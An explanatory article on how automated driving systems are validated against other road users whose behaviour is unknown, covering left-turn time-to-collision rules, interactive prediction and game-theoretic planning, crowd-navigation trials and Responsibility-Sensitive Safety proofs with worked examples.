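# How automated vehicles are validated against road users whose behaviour is not known in advance

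## What has to be validated when other road users decide for themselves

An automated driving system (ADS), such as the one in a driverless taxi, is the hardware and software that does all the driving within stated conditions, with no human driver supervising while it is active. Validating an ADS means establishing that it is acceptably safe for the use its maker intends. Some of this work resembles the validation of any machine, such as checking that the brakes hold or that the software handles a failed sensor. It is harder to validate how the system deals with nearby drivers, riders and pedestrians (called "agents" in technical papers), because they make decisions that the maker can neither see nor control, often in response to what the vehicle has just done.

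Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that the UN forum that harmonises vehicle standards adopted the first international regulation for driverless systems on 24 June 2026. The regulation gives manufacturers a common method for presenting evidence of safety, but the strength of that evidence still depends on how well it accounts for other road users.

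### Four steps and a left turn

An ADS repeats four steps many times a second, each time with new sensor data. It detects objects by turning the signals from cameras, radar and lidar (ranging by laser) into a list, with a position, speed and heading for each object. It predicts where each moving object will be over the next several seconds. It uses those forecasts to plan a path and speed for its own vehicle. Then it acts on the plan through the steering, motor and brakes.

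The prediction step usually yields several possible futures, each with a probability, which engineers call multimodal prediction. *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues, 2021) describes a model of this kind built at the driverless-taxi company Waymo and the University of Pennsylvania. The model takes two seconds of each vehicle's past movement and forecasts several distinct futures, covering the next fifteen seconds, for each of up to twenty nearby vehicles.

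The unprotected left turn shows most of the difficulty. In a country that drives on the right, a car with an ADS waits at a junction to turn left. Its light is green, but no signal holds back the oncoming traffic, and one car is approaching. Among the 21 driving behaviours in the taxonomy *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026), this turn has the highest safety load. The automated car has to leave enough of a gap to the oncoming traffic, avoid anyone in the crosswalks, and stay stable through the curve, while obeying the signal and the right-of-way rules.

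The taxonomy also includes a rule that the turning car may go only when the time to collision (TTC) with the oncoming car is at least some threshold. TTC is the number of seconds until two road users would collide if both kept their present speed and course. While the turning car is waiting, the useful version of TTC is the time the oncoming car needs to reach the point where the two paths cross.

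Suppose a maker sets the threshold at five seconds. Engineers can then verify the software, which means checking that it meets its specification, by running it through thousands of cases and confirming that it never starts a turn when TTC is below five seconds. Validation has to establish whether five seconds is enough and whether TTC is a sensible basis for the decision, so a car can pass verification and still fail validation. The specification is often the weak part, and the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists incomplete, inconsistent or untestable requirements among the difficulties that testers of autonomous systems face.

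The five-second rule could go wrong because TTC at the moment of decision is the same whatever the oncoming driver does next. An oncoming car 90 metres from the crossing point and travelling at 59 km/h has a TTC of 5.5 seconds, so the rule permits the turn. If the driver holds that speed, the car arrives in 5.5 seconds. If the driver accelerates at a brisk but ordinary 2 metres per second squared, it arrives in about 4.3 seconds. If the driver brakes at the same rate, it stops some 23 metres short of the crossing point.

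### What the oncoming driver will do

In this field, a policy is the rule by which an agent chooses what to do in each situation. The makers of the ADS can at least run and inspect its policy. The oncoming driver also has a policy, but nobody has a copy of it, and the driver may not be able to put it into words.

The outward signs of what a road user intends are ambiguous. *DriveFoundry* (2026), a work on data and models for automated driving, includes a question-and-answer example in which an oncoming car flashes its headlights at a vehicle waiting to turn left. The recommended answer is that the flash may be a warning, so the turning car should judge by position and movement instead.

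Policies also differ from one driver to the next. Left turns provide unusually direct measurements of this, though for the turning driver. Ragland, Arroyo and colleagues (2005), in *Gap acceptance for vehicles turning left across on-coming traffic*, filmed five intersections in the San Francisco Bay Area and timed the gaps that drivers took or refused. Drivers refused every gap shorter than three seconds and took every gap longer than twelve. They took 15% of gaps at 4.1 seconds, 50% at 6.0 and 85% at 8.6. At 5.5 seconds, the gap used in the arithmetic above, some drivers therefore go and others wait. The gap length that drivers took half the time also varied by intersection, from 5.6 seconds at one to 7.6 at another. The pooled figures rule out a single threshold for all drivers, but they do not give the shares of bold and cautious drivers, because a cautious driver who refuses four gaps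 in a row is counted four times.

Those measurements apply directly when the roles are reversed and a human turns left in front of the automated car. The human is supposed to give way, but *Comprehensive Reactive Safety* (2022) argues that drivers break this rule often enough that an automated car must be ready to yield. Its planner prepares a strategy with two branches, one for a turning car that brakes and one for a turning car that keeps going, because what the driver will do is not yet determined at planning time.

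The other driver's choice also depends on what the ADS does. If the turning car creeps forward, the oncoming driver may ease off, or may speed up to close the gap. *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues, 2018) describes planning and prediction as strongly coupled, because the car cannot finish predicting the other driver's response until it has chosen its own move, and cannot sensibly choose that move without the prediction. A car that treats every oncoming driver as unresponsive may wait at a busy junction indefinitely, an example of the freezing robot problem.

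Tolstaya and colleagues give this dependence a measure. Call the turning car A and the oncoming car B. Their model produces two forecasts for B, one that takes no account of A's plan and one that supposes A will follow a particular path $\mathbf{s}^A$. The influence of that plan on B is the distance between the two forecasts:

$$D_{\text{KL}}\left[p(S^B|\mathbf{s}^A)\,\|\,p(S^B)\right]$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero when A's plan makes no difference to B. In a test on more than eight million pairs of vehicles, forecasts that accounted for A's path had about 10% less error than forecasts that did not. That average covers every pair in a scene, including vehicles that do not interact, so the effect in a left turn is probably larger.

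People's responses still have to be measured rather than assumed. *In the driver's mind* (2024) reports a driving-simulator experiment on overtaking, in which people decided whether to pull out in front of an oncoming car based on its initial distance and time of arrival. Whether that car then sped up or slowed down made no substantial difference to their choice. A planner that relied on small changes in its own vehicle's speed to influence these drivers would have had little effect on them.

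### Why recordings do not settle the matter

Companies have recorded a great deal of traffic to learn from. The training set that Tolstaya and colleagues used, for example, holds 18 years of continuous driving and 1.9 billion tracked vehicles. But each scene in it happened only once. If a driver waiting to turn let an oncoming car pass, the recording shows that car passing at speed, but not what its driver would have done if the waiting driver had pulled out. More recordings of drivers who waited would not supply that information.

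Scenes in which a driver did turn across oncoming traffic are only a limited guide to how oncoming drivers respond. Drivers tend to turn when the oncoming car is far off or already slowing. A model trained on such scenes can learn that oncoming cars slow down when someone turns across them, even though some of the slowing came first and prompted the turn. If an ADS relied on this correlation and pulled out in front of a driver who had not slowed, the correlation would no longer hold, because it came from drivers who tended to wait for safer moments.

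It matters whether a test lets other cars respond. In an open-loop test, engineers run the system on recorded traffic, and its actions don't affect the other cars. *NuPlan* (2021), a widely used planning benchmark, includes an open-loop task that scores a planner on how closely its plan matches what the human driver in the recording did. The plan never controls a vehicle. A planner that waits where the human went loses points even if waiting was safe.

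In a closed-loop test, the system's actions change what happens next. *NuPlan* distinguishes two forms. In the non-reactive form, the tested car moves as it decides while all other road users replay a recording. An oncoming car can then drive into the tested car as it turns, where any human would have braked. *NuPlan* cites earlier work in which replayed vehicles caused the vast majority of failures in closed-loop simulation. In the reactive form, simulated road users ("sim agents") respond to the tested car. This removes such collisions, but the result is only as reliable as the policy that someone wrote or trained for the sim agents. *DriveE2E* (2025), a later benchmark, keeps the replayed traffic because it is real, and notes that reactive models can be unstable or unrealistic.

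### Scenarios, operating limits and the safety case

A scenario describes a traffic situation that testers can run. It specifies the road layout, the road users present, their positions and speeds, and what they do next. *Are you sure?* (2024), a simulator study of human left turns, used four versions of one scenario, in which the oncoming car started 70 or 90 metres away and arrived in 5.5 or 6.5 seconds. The car always held a constant speed, which was sensible for studying the turning driver but fixed in advance the behaviour that an ADS would need to find out. Anyone who writes a scenario has to choose a policy for the other road user, even if only by default.

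Which scenarios are relevant depends on the operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, speeds, weather and traffic the maker designs the ADS for. The standards body ASAM contrasts a shuttle on fixed urban routes among pedestrians and cyclists with a system for divided motorways in dry weather. The motorway system never encounters an unprotected left turn. The maker has to show that the vehicle drives safely inside the ODD. According to the University of York's *Defining the operating environment*, the maker also has to show that the vehicle detects when the ODD's conditions no longer hold and then reaches a safe state. If there is no driver to take over, that safe state is the minimal risk condition, usually a stop. A maker can exclude snow or fast roads from the ODD, but it can hardly exclude impatient drivers if the vehicle is to drive in a city.

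A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) stresses the argument, since test reports do not make a safety case until someone has set out how each result supports the claim that no unreasonable risk remains. For the left turn, the argument would have to justify each step, from observed drivers to the threshold, from the threshold to the tests, and from the tests to the junctions in the ODD. The drafts of the UN regulation rely more on safety cases and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, as Japan's representative explained in a session report reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs, a tracker of vehicle rules.

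### The kinds of evidence

Makers, researchers and regulators have built up nine kinds of evidence that bear on other road users, and each can show something different.

- Theory and experiments on planning among people who react can show whether a vehicle that expects others to respond gets through situations where a more timid planner stalls.
- Proofs can show that the vehicle will not cause a collision so long as other road users stay within stated assumptions.
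- Prediction tests on recorded traffic can show how close a forecast comes to what people did on the day.
- Simulation with road users that react can show how the vehicle handles many variations of an encounter, including ones too dangerous to stage.
- Scenario tests for regulatory approval can show that the vehicle meets a common standard in a chosen set of encounters.
- Crash and recall reports, some of which concern left turns, can show how a vehicle misread a real person.
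- Crash rates of driverless fleets can show how often the vehicles crash, compared with human drivers, whatever the cause.
- Observation of people near automated vehicles can show whether they behave differently once they know that no human is driving.
- Trials of vehicle-to-everything (V2X) radio messages can show whether the turning car does better when the oncoming one announces its intentions, and whether it can tell when the announcement is false.

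### Why military testers study road traffic

People who test military systems follow this work closely. Their machines run a similar cycle, which the Department of Defense guidebook calls observe, orient, decide, act, and road traffic is by far the largest body of experience with autonomous machines among agents whose policies are unknown. A commentary by Mind Matters (2019) noted that there are plenty of roads on which to tune a self-driving car but few wars in which to tune a weapon. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a research centre that advises the Pentagon, uses the car to explain why exhaustive testing becomes infeasible as systems grow. It adds that statistical sampling will not solve the problem, since nobody is likely to know the right distributions to sample from "even in the absence of an adversary".

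The comparison with military AI is weaker here because road users, unlike adversaries, mostly want to avoid a collision. When a car turns left a second too early, the oncoming driver usually brakes and no crash is recorded, so part of the safety in crash-free miles comes from other drivers. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, Jack Shanahan, the Pentagon's first AI chief, said of the military case that "the adversary always gets a vote". An opponent in the oncoming car who knew that the system turns whenever the time to collision exceeds five seconds could approach with a gap of five and a half seconds and then accelerate.

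## Theory and experiments on planning among people who react

An automated vehicle can avoid every collision and still fail because it never finds a moment to go, and a test that counts only collisions would miss this failure. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, described it in robots that move through crowds, where it is known as the freezing robot problem. Once the surroundings reach a certain complexity, the planning software rates every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours. The same problem can keep a car waiting at a busy left turn. Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, adds the examples of a car that never manages to merge on a highway and a car that gets stuck at a four-way stop.

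### Why better forecasts do not cure it

The obvious suspect is uncertainty. Many planners forecast each person separately, on the assumption that the person will roughly keep their present speed and direction. A standard tool for this, the Kalman filter, holds the uncertainty of the forecast in a matrix $\Sigma$ and updates it at each time step:

$$\Sigma_{t+1} = A\,\Sigma_t A^{\top} + F W F^{\top}$$

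The first term carries the present uncertainty forward through a model of motion, $A$. The second adds the random accelerations, $W$, that the person might make. While a robot tracks someone, each new measurement shrinks $\Sigma$, but a forecast has no new measurements, so its uncertainty keeps growing.

The area that walkers might occupy grows quickly compared with the space available. If a robot knows each walker's velocity to within 0.3 metres per second, then five seconds ahead each walker could be anywhere in a circle of radius 1.5 metres, which covers about 7 square metres. Five such circles cover about 35 square metres if they don't overlap, which is more than the whole floor of a small canteen.

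Many researchers therefore tried to sharpen the forecasts. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argues that this cannot work in general, and the argument is short. A planner of the usual kind picks the robot path $f^R$ with the lowest expected cost $c$, which adds up the length of the path and penalties for colliding with anyone. Now give the planner perfect knowledge of the paths $\bar z^1, \dots, \bar z^n$ that the $n$ people will take. The expectation disappears, and what remains is

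$$J(f^R, n) = c(f^R, \bar z^1, \dots, \bar z^n)$$

Even with perfect forecasts, each extra person fills more of a fixed floor area, so the cost of the best path rises with $n$, and the robot freezes once the crowd is dense enough. Uncertainty about people's movements can only raise the cost further, because it adds places where they might be.

The argument gives no figure for "dense enough", and Trautman accepts that sharper forecasts help in sparser crowds. It depends on the assumption that people's paths stay the same whatever the robot does. Motorway traffic shows why this assumption is wrong. If the cars in the near lane are two seconds apart and a merging car needs four seconds, a perfect forecast of what those drivers would do if nobody merged contains no usable gap. People still merge in such traffic every day because another driver slows down.

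### Modelling people who make room

Trautman's remedy is to forecast the robot and the people together, with a model called interacting Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, and here each function is a path that gives a position at every moment. The model starts with a separate distribution for each person, which favours fairly straight, gently curving paths. The robot also gets a distribution, with its destination entered as if it were a measurement at the last time step.

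The model then multiplies these separate distributions together, along with one more factor that couples them:

$$p(f^R, f \mid z) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\psi(f^R, f)\prod_{i} p(f^i \mid z^i)$$

Here $f$ stands for the people's paths, $z$ for the measurements so far, and $Z$ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The product runs over the people and the robot. The coupling factor $\psi$ is itself a product, over every pair and every time step, of a term that depends on the distance $d$ between the two:

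$$1 - \alpha \exp\left(-\frac{d^2}{2h^2}\right)$$

The constant $h$ sets the width of the safety margin and $\alpha$ its strength. With $\alpha$ at 0.99, two paths that meet at the same spot keep only 1% of their original weight. At a distance of $h$ they keep 40%, and at three times $h$ they keep 99%. The likely combinations of paths are therefore those in which the people and the robot bend around each other. The robot finds the most likely combination, takes the first step of its own path, and recalculates with new measurements.

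Trautman considered a simpler model that forecasts how people will react to a given robot path, but rejected the version in which everyone gives way to the robot, because it would make the robot obnoxious and possibly dangerous. In the joint model, nobody has priority. If a person keeps coming, the measurements of that person gradually outweigh the initial expectation of cooperation, and the robot steers around them.

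### The dining-hall trials

Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, tested the idea in a Caltech dining hall at lunchtime, with five to thirty people present. A wheeled robot had to cross six metres of a 20-square-metre area between the buffet, the pizza counter and the soda fountain. The researchers completed 488 runs over about three months. Overhead cameras tracked the diners, and the software received data on only the five people most likely to collide with the robot. Diners could barely see the robot's first design in a crowd, so the researchers gave it a torso, a tablet for a face and a sun hat.

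The experiment compared several planners with people steering the robot by remote control. One non-cooperative planner forecast each diner's path separately, allowing for several possible destinations. Two cooperative planners used interacting Gaussian processes, one with a single destination per diner and one with several. A run counted as unsafe if the robot came within a metre of someone and neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision. The test operator then stopped the robot.

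| Planner | Runs | Unsafe runs | Share unsafe | Share unsafe, adjusted for crowd density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-cooperative | 126 | 80 | 63% | 63% |
| Cooperative, one destination | 89 | 25 | 28% | 42% |
| Cooperative, several destinations | 108 | 21 | 19% | 32% |

The first four columns give the published result, in which the non-cooperative planner was unsafe more than three times as often as the better cooperative one. The last column corrects for differences in the crowds the planners faced. Of the non-cooperative planner's 126 runs, 58 took place in the four densest bands that the published chart distinguishes by failure rate, compared with only 21 of the better cooperative planner's 108. The correction applies each planner's failure rate in each density band to the non-cooperative planner's mix of crowds. This reduces the cooperative planner's advantage from a factor of three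 to a factor of two, which is still large, though some of the densest bands contain only two or three runs.

The non-cooperative planner failed because it could find no safe way through the diners and crept along the walls, which the robot was too imprecise to do without trouble. The cooperative planners headed into the crowd, and people made room. Another planner, which drove straight ahead and slowed for anyone in the way, was safe by design but made no progress once density passed 0.55 people per square metre.

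Trautman and colleagues say that their best planner performed comparably with the human operators at densities near one person per square metre, where people stand shoulder to shoulder. This is true of the time the robot took but not of safety, since all five of that planner's runs in the two densest bands ended in an emergency stop, and the operators' runs never did. The operator who walked within a few metres of the robot may also have changed how the diners behaved. The robot's top speed in these trials was around 0.3 metres per second, so a diner who misjudged it had plenty of time to step aside, unlike a driver facing a turning car.

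### Driving as a game

In a crowd, it is reasonable to assume that everyone wants to make room, but drivers have their own destinations, which sometimes compete. Dragan models the encounter between an automated car and a human driver as a two-player game. Each player has a reward function, which scores how well things go for that player and depends on what both players do. Neither player knows the other's function exactly.

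The textbook solution to such a game is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing alone. Take two cars whose paths cross. Going first is worth 1 to a driver, waiting is worth 0, and a crash is worth −100. If one car goes and the other waits, neither driver gains by switching, so there are two equilibria, one for each car going first. In a third, each driver goes at random with a probability of 1 in 101, so both wait in 98% of encounters and crash in about one in 10,000. Even a planner that solves the game perfectly can't tell which of the three the other driver is following.

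Dragan lists this among three reasons for not modelling people as players who solve the game. The other two are that solving it takes too much computation and that people don't make everyday decisions that way.

A common way around the problem is a leader-follower, or Stackelberg, solution, in which one player commits to a move and the other picks the best reply. In the crossing example this leaves one answer, because once the leader goes, the follower's best choice is to wait. But it only works if the two drivers agree on who leads. Two automated cars from different makers, both planning as leaders, would both go. A policy that learned by self-play, driving among copies of itself, could have similar trouble with human drivers who never learned its conventions.

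### Planning against a driver who responds

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, built a planner with the car as leader. It works in three steps. First, the researchers learn the human's reward function $R_H$ from examples of driving, by inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from what people did to the reward that would explain it. Second, for any plan $\mathbf{u}_R$ that the car is considering, the planner computes the human's best response from the current situation $x^0$:

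$$\mathbf{u}_H^*(\mathbf{u}_R) = \arg\max_{\mathbf{u}_H} R_H(x^0, \mathbf{u}_R, \mathbf{u}_H)$$

Third, it picks the plan that scores best for the car once the human has responded:

$$\mathbf{u}_R^* = \arg\max_{\mathbf{u}_R} R_R(x^0, \mathbf{u}_R, \mathbf{u}_H^*(\mathbf{u}_R))$$

The car carries out the first action of that plan, observes what has happened, and starts again.

Nobody programmed the resulting manoeuvres. The car merged in front of a person to make them slow down. It blocked two lanes to move a driver into a third. At an intersection where it was better for the person to go first, it backed up slightly, and they went.

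The researchers then had people drive in a simulator alongside the car. According to Dragan, who worked on the project, the car's reward was significantly higher than when it treated people as moving obstacles. Because the reward measures how well the car met its own objective, the result shows that the car could influence people to its advantage, but gives little information about how close those encounters came to a crash. In the simulator experiment on overtaking described earlier, people barely responded to changes in an oncoming car's speed, which suggests that some kinds of influence are much weaker than others.

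The learned reward function can also be wrong in a systematic way. *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (2020) looked at an automated car waiting to turn left while a human driver approaches a light that may turn red. The car needs to predict whether the human will try to make the light. When the light rarely turned red, accelerating was the better choice, and a model that treated people as roughly rational predicted that they would accelerate, but they preferred to stop. A model that allowed for people overestimating small risks predicted this correctly. The rational model's mistake would only have made the car wait needlessly, but predicting that drivers would stop when they meant to accelerate would be much worse.

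Fisac and colleagues thought the leader-follower assumption was too strong, because it requires the human to know the car's plan several seconds ahead and accept it as fixed. Their planner has two levels. The upper level covers the next five seconds in half-second steps, using a simplified model of the cars' motion. At each step the human responds only to the car's current action, so the car leads for half a second at a time. The upper level works backwards from the end of the five seconds to calculate how good each situation is for the car. The lower level uses a detailed model of the car's motion, plans only the next half second, and aims for situations that the upper level rated highly.

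They ran this planner on a simulated two-lane highway against a simulated driver. In the overtaking test, with only the lower level, the planner accelerated, then braked and stayed behind the simulated driver. The two-level planner changed lanes, passed at almost 40 metres per second (about 144 km/h, well above its target speed), and moved back in.

Two of their other tests bear more directly on safety. When the lower level used the leader-follower calculation of Sadigh and colleagues, the car tried to merge before it had passed the human, and the two collided. In the other test, the simulated human held a slow, steady speed, as a driver who wasn't paying attention to the car behind might. A planner that looked two seconds ahead on the leader-follower assumption kept predicting that she would speed up out of its way, and had to brake abruptly when she didn't. Both failures happened in simulation,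 with no human participants.

Accounting for the car's influence on people also takes computing time. *Dynamically Switching Human Prediction Models for Efficient Planning* (2021) found that planning with a model of people who respond to the car took about four times as long as planning with a naive model. Fisac and colleagues handle one human at a time because the computation grows exponentially with the number of vehicles.

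### The chance that the other driver yields

The payoffs from the crossing example show how much a car's own influence can matter. Call the chance that the other driver yields $p$. Going is worth $p \times 1 - (1-p) \times 100$ and waiting is worth 0, so the car should go only if

$$p > \frac{100}{101} \approx 0.990$$

Suppose that drivers yield 90% of the time to a car that waits passively and 99.9% of the time to one that has begun to edge forward. Suppose also that going is worth 1 if the driver yields and −100 if not. A planner that ignores its influence on other drivers uses the 90% figure for every plan, so it values going at 0.9 − 10, or −9.1, and never goes. A planner that includes its influence values edging forward and then going at 0.999 − 0.1, or about 0.9 per encounter.

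More experience won't correct the first planner, because it never edges forward. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) shows this problem in an automated car that had to estimate how fast a nearby driver wanted to travel. A version that only watched grew more confident in a wrong estimate, that the driver wanted to go no faster than the automated car. A version that manoeuvred to test the driver's preference helped the driver into a faster lane, and the driver's speed rose by 20%.

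Wrongly assuming that the car has influence is the more dangerous mistake, though. If the car assumes 99.9% and the true figure is 90%, it loses 9.1 per encounter on average and crashes in one turn out of ten. A car that wrongly assumes it has no influence misses a gain of only 0.9. With these numbers, a car unsure which figure is right should go only if it is at least 91% confident in the higher one.

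### When the other driver does not yield

The main objection to these planners is that they rely on other people to prevent crashes. Even in the favourable case above, the car that edges forward and then goes regardless crashes once in a thousand encounters, which no regulator would accept for a routine turn. The payoffs also penalise crashes too lightly. With a crash penalty of 10,000 instead of 100, the threshold rises to 0.9999, and the car should wait even when 99.9% of drivers would yield.

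The usual reply is that the car doesn't have to decide everything at once. It can edge forward while it is still able to stop short of the other car's path, and choose after seeing how the other driver reacts. The two-branch planner in *Comprehensive Reactive Safety* takes this approach. How much it helps depends on how clearly drivers reveal what they're about to do. Suppose that one second after the car edges forward, 95% of the drivers who will yield are visibly slowing, and 2% of those who won't yield also appear to be slowing, perhaps because of sensor noise.

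- If the oncoming car seems to slow, the chance that its driver will yield rises from 0.999 to about 0.99998, and the car goes.
- If it doesn't seem to slow, the chance falls to about 0.98, which is below the threshold, and the car waits.

The crash rate drops from one in 1,000 encounters to one in 50,000. The car now waits in about 5% of encounters, but the average value per encounter still rises from 0.90 to 0.95 because there are fewer crashes. The plan is worth carrying out even with a crash cost of 10,000.

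The calculation is a simple case of inferring what type of driver is coming. Dragan gives the general form. The planner holds a belief $b(\theta)$ over the hidden parameters $\theta$ of the human's reward function, such as how much this driver minds being delayed, and updates it with each action it sees:

$$b'(\theta) \propto b(\theta)\, P(\mathbf{u}_H \mid x^0, \mathbf{u}_R, \theta)$$

The last factor is the probability that a driver of type $\theta$ would act as this one did, given what the car was doing. In the model, actions are exponentially more likely the more reward they give that driver, so people do roughly what suits them, with some errors.

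A car can also act to learn about other drivers. In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) gave their planner an extra reward for reducing its uncertainty about the other driver, and the car began to inch forward at intersections to see whether it could go. These movements revealed the other driver's style and attentiveness much better than passive observation did.

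A planner's confidence in its model of people matters as much as the model itself. Fisac and colleagues varied the inverse temperature, a number that sets how reliably the simulated human picks the better option. Suppose braking is worth 5 points more to a driver than carrying on. At an inverse temperature of 1, the driver has a 0.7% chance of carrying on anyway, and at 0.3 the chance is 18%. In the overtaking test, the car passed the human at a setting of 1 and stayed behind at settings below 0.3. To show that its vehicle is safe, a maker therefore has to justify the setting it uses, and good performance in simulation doesn't justify it if the simulated drivers share the planner's assumptions.

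Testing people directly is slow because the probabilities are so close to one. To show with 95% confidence that more than 99% of drivers yield to an edging car, a maker would need about 300 encounters in which every driver yielded. To show 99.9%, it would need about 3,000. These encounters would have to cover the range of junctions in the ODD, since drivers' willingness to accept a gap varied a good deal between the intersections that Ragland and colleagues filmed. A car that kept a formally safe distance whatever other road users did would not need this testing, but it may freeze.

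The figures can also go out of date once people work out how the vehicle behaves, as pedestrians might if they learn that a car always stops for them. In the dining hall, the robot turned on the spot to find a clear direction when someone blocked its way. One diner noticed this and kept stepping round to stay in front of it.

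## Proofs of safety that rest on assumptions about others

A car can be safe without predicting what other drivers will do if it leaves enough room for the worst they might do. Engineers who take this approach assume only limits on other drivers' behaviour, such as how hard the car in front can brake. They then prove that their own car won't cause a crash as long as everyone stays within those limits.

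The best-known model of this kind is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from the driver-assistance company Mobileye. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) because they thought test mileage could never prove a car safe. To show a rate of one fatal crash per billion hours, a fleet would have to drive about 30 billion miles, and start again after every change to the planning software. RSS is meant to guarantee only that the car will not be at fault in a crash, because no car can rule out every crash. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can't stop the cars beside it from swerving into it, and could avoid that risk only by not driving.

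### The safe following distance

On a single lane, the rear car has to stay far enough back to stop if the front car suddenly brakes. The smallest safe gap is

$$d_{\min} = \left[ \rho v_r + \frac{a\rho^2}{2} + \frac{u^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}} \right]_+$$

- $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars.
- $\rho$ is the response time, during which the rear car has not yet started to brake.
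- $a$ is the most the rear car may accelerate during that time, and $u = v_r + a\rho$ is the speed it can have reached by the end of it.
- $b_{\min}$ is the weakest braking the rear car will then apply.
- $b_{\max}$ is the hardest braking that the proof allows for in the front car.
- The subscript $+$ means that a negative result counts as zero.

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, and the third gives its braking distance from the speed it has reached by then. The last term subtracts the front car's braking distance.

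Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond, accelerating at up to 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The front car brakes at 8 m/s² or less. In the worst case, the rear car travels 10.25 metres while responding and 55.1 metres while braking, and the front car stops in 25 metres. The rear car therefore needs a gap of about 40.4 metres.

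If the front car can brake at 10 m/s², it stops in 20 metres instead of 25, and the rear car needs a gap of about 45.4 metres. The guarantee fails at the old distance. In the worst case the formula considers, the rear car hits the stationary front car at about 6 metres per second.

A crash is still unlikely, because the formula's other assumptions are cautious. According to *ScenePilot* (2026), the caution comes mainly from the response window and the weak braking assumed for the rear car. A rear car that held its speed for half a second and then braked at 8 m/s² would need a gap of only 15 metres behind a front car braking at 10 m/s². In practice, a cautious assumption often compensates for a violated one, but the proof doesn't guarantee this.

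### How the proof works

The proof is an induction over time. A situation is dangerous when the gap is smaller than $d_{\min}$. The rear car starts from rest in a safe situation, and no collision can happen until the gap shrinks to $d_{\min}$. At that moment the car has just enough room to respond and brake. It must then brake at $b_{\min}$ or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped, and once stopped it must not set off while the gap is unsafe. Either way, it is back in a situation like the one it started from, so the same argument applies to the next dangerous moment.

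*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a machine-checked version of this proof for travel along the lane, made with the theorem prover KeYmaera X. Under the rules, the car calculates separately how much each nearby vehicle limits its acceleration, then obeys the strictest limit. Computation therefore grows linearly with the number of vehicles, rather than exponentially as in the game-based planner of Fisac and colleagues.

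The proof assumes that the speeds, the gap and the car's own braking are known. If a slippery road limits the rear car's braking to 3 m/s² while the front car can still brake at 8 m/s², the required gap in the example is 58.8 metres. *VLM-CASE* (2026) describes a version that adjusts the assumed braking to the road surface and adds distance in poor visibility.

For two cars facing each other in one lane, the RSS safe distance is the sum of both stopping distances. With the same figures, and both cars braking at 4 m/s², that is about 131 metres. The proof holds only if the oncoming driver responds and brakes. If the driver doesn't, the cars still crash, though the driver is to blame under RSS.

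### What wider limits cost

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues could have avoided the problem with the front car's brakes by assuming that the front car might stop instantly. The proof would then hold however hard that car braked, but the rear car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as stationary. The table changes only the front car's assumed braking from the example. The last column is calculated for a lane in which every car is five metres long and keeps exactly the safe gap.

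| Hardest braking assumed for the front car | Safe gap | Gap in seconds | Cars per hour in one lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 32.0 m | 1.6 | 1,940 |
| 8 m/s² | 40.4 m | 2.0 | 1,590 |
| 10 m/s² | 45.4 m | 2.3 | 1,430 |
| No limit | 65.4 m | 3.3 | 1,020 |

Merging requires more space, because the human behind is now driving the rear car. If that driver needs 1.5 seconds to respond, the safe gap behind the merging car is 73.4 metres. Adding the 40.4 metres in front and the car's own length, the automated car needs a space of almost 119 metres, or about six seconds of traffic, and on a busy road it may wait a very long time for one. Narrower assumptions about the driver behind would let it merge sooner, but the proof would cover fewer drivers. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) describes setting the parameters as the way a society chooses its balance between safety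 and usefulness, and predicts that the choice will differ between cultures.

### Who chooses the limits

The values assumed for other road users' behaviour can't be derived mathematically, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to set them. The engineering association IEEE has since published a standard, IEEE 2846-2022. For a set of scenarios, it lists the minimum assumptions about others' reasonably foreseeable behaviour that developers must consider in a safety model. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) illustrates the difficulty of choosing assumptions with the example of people who could, in principle, jump sideways into the road at any moment. A car that allowed for this would have to drive very slowly past every pavement with people on it.

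The standard names the assumptions but doesn't set their values. According to *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024), the standard covers only a minimum set of assumptions about motion, leaves regulators or manufacturers to refine them, and doesn't settle how the ODD should affect them. A companion IEEE document, 3321-2024, gives guidance on finding values for a scenario, updating them as the scenario unfolds, and checking them against the safety model's resulting behaviour. A 2025 amendment to the standard adds scenarios and road users.

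Assumed values can come from recorded traffic. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (2023) uses such data to derive bounds for four scenarios and ties each bound to a measurable rate of occurrence. Some behaviour will always fall outside such a bound. If drivers brake harder than 8 m/s² in one emergency stop out of a thousand, a maker that assumes they never do has no proof of safety for that stop, and has to explain in its safety case why the remaining risk is acceptable. Approval rules set some of the values for the maker. An armed opponent could exceed any assumed value on purpose.

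### Everywhere the other car could be

Reachability analysis makes fewer assumptions about the other driver. It computes the reachable set, which contains every position a road user could occupy at each future moment, given limits on how fast the road user can accelerate, brake and steer. The automated car then plans a path that avoids these positions.

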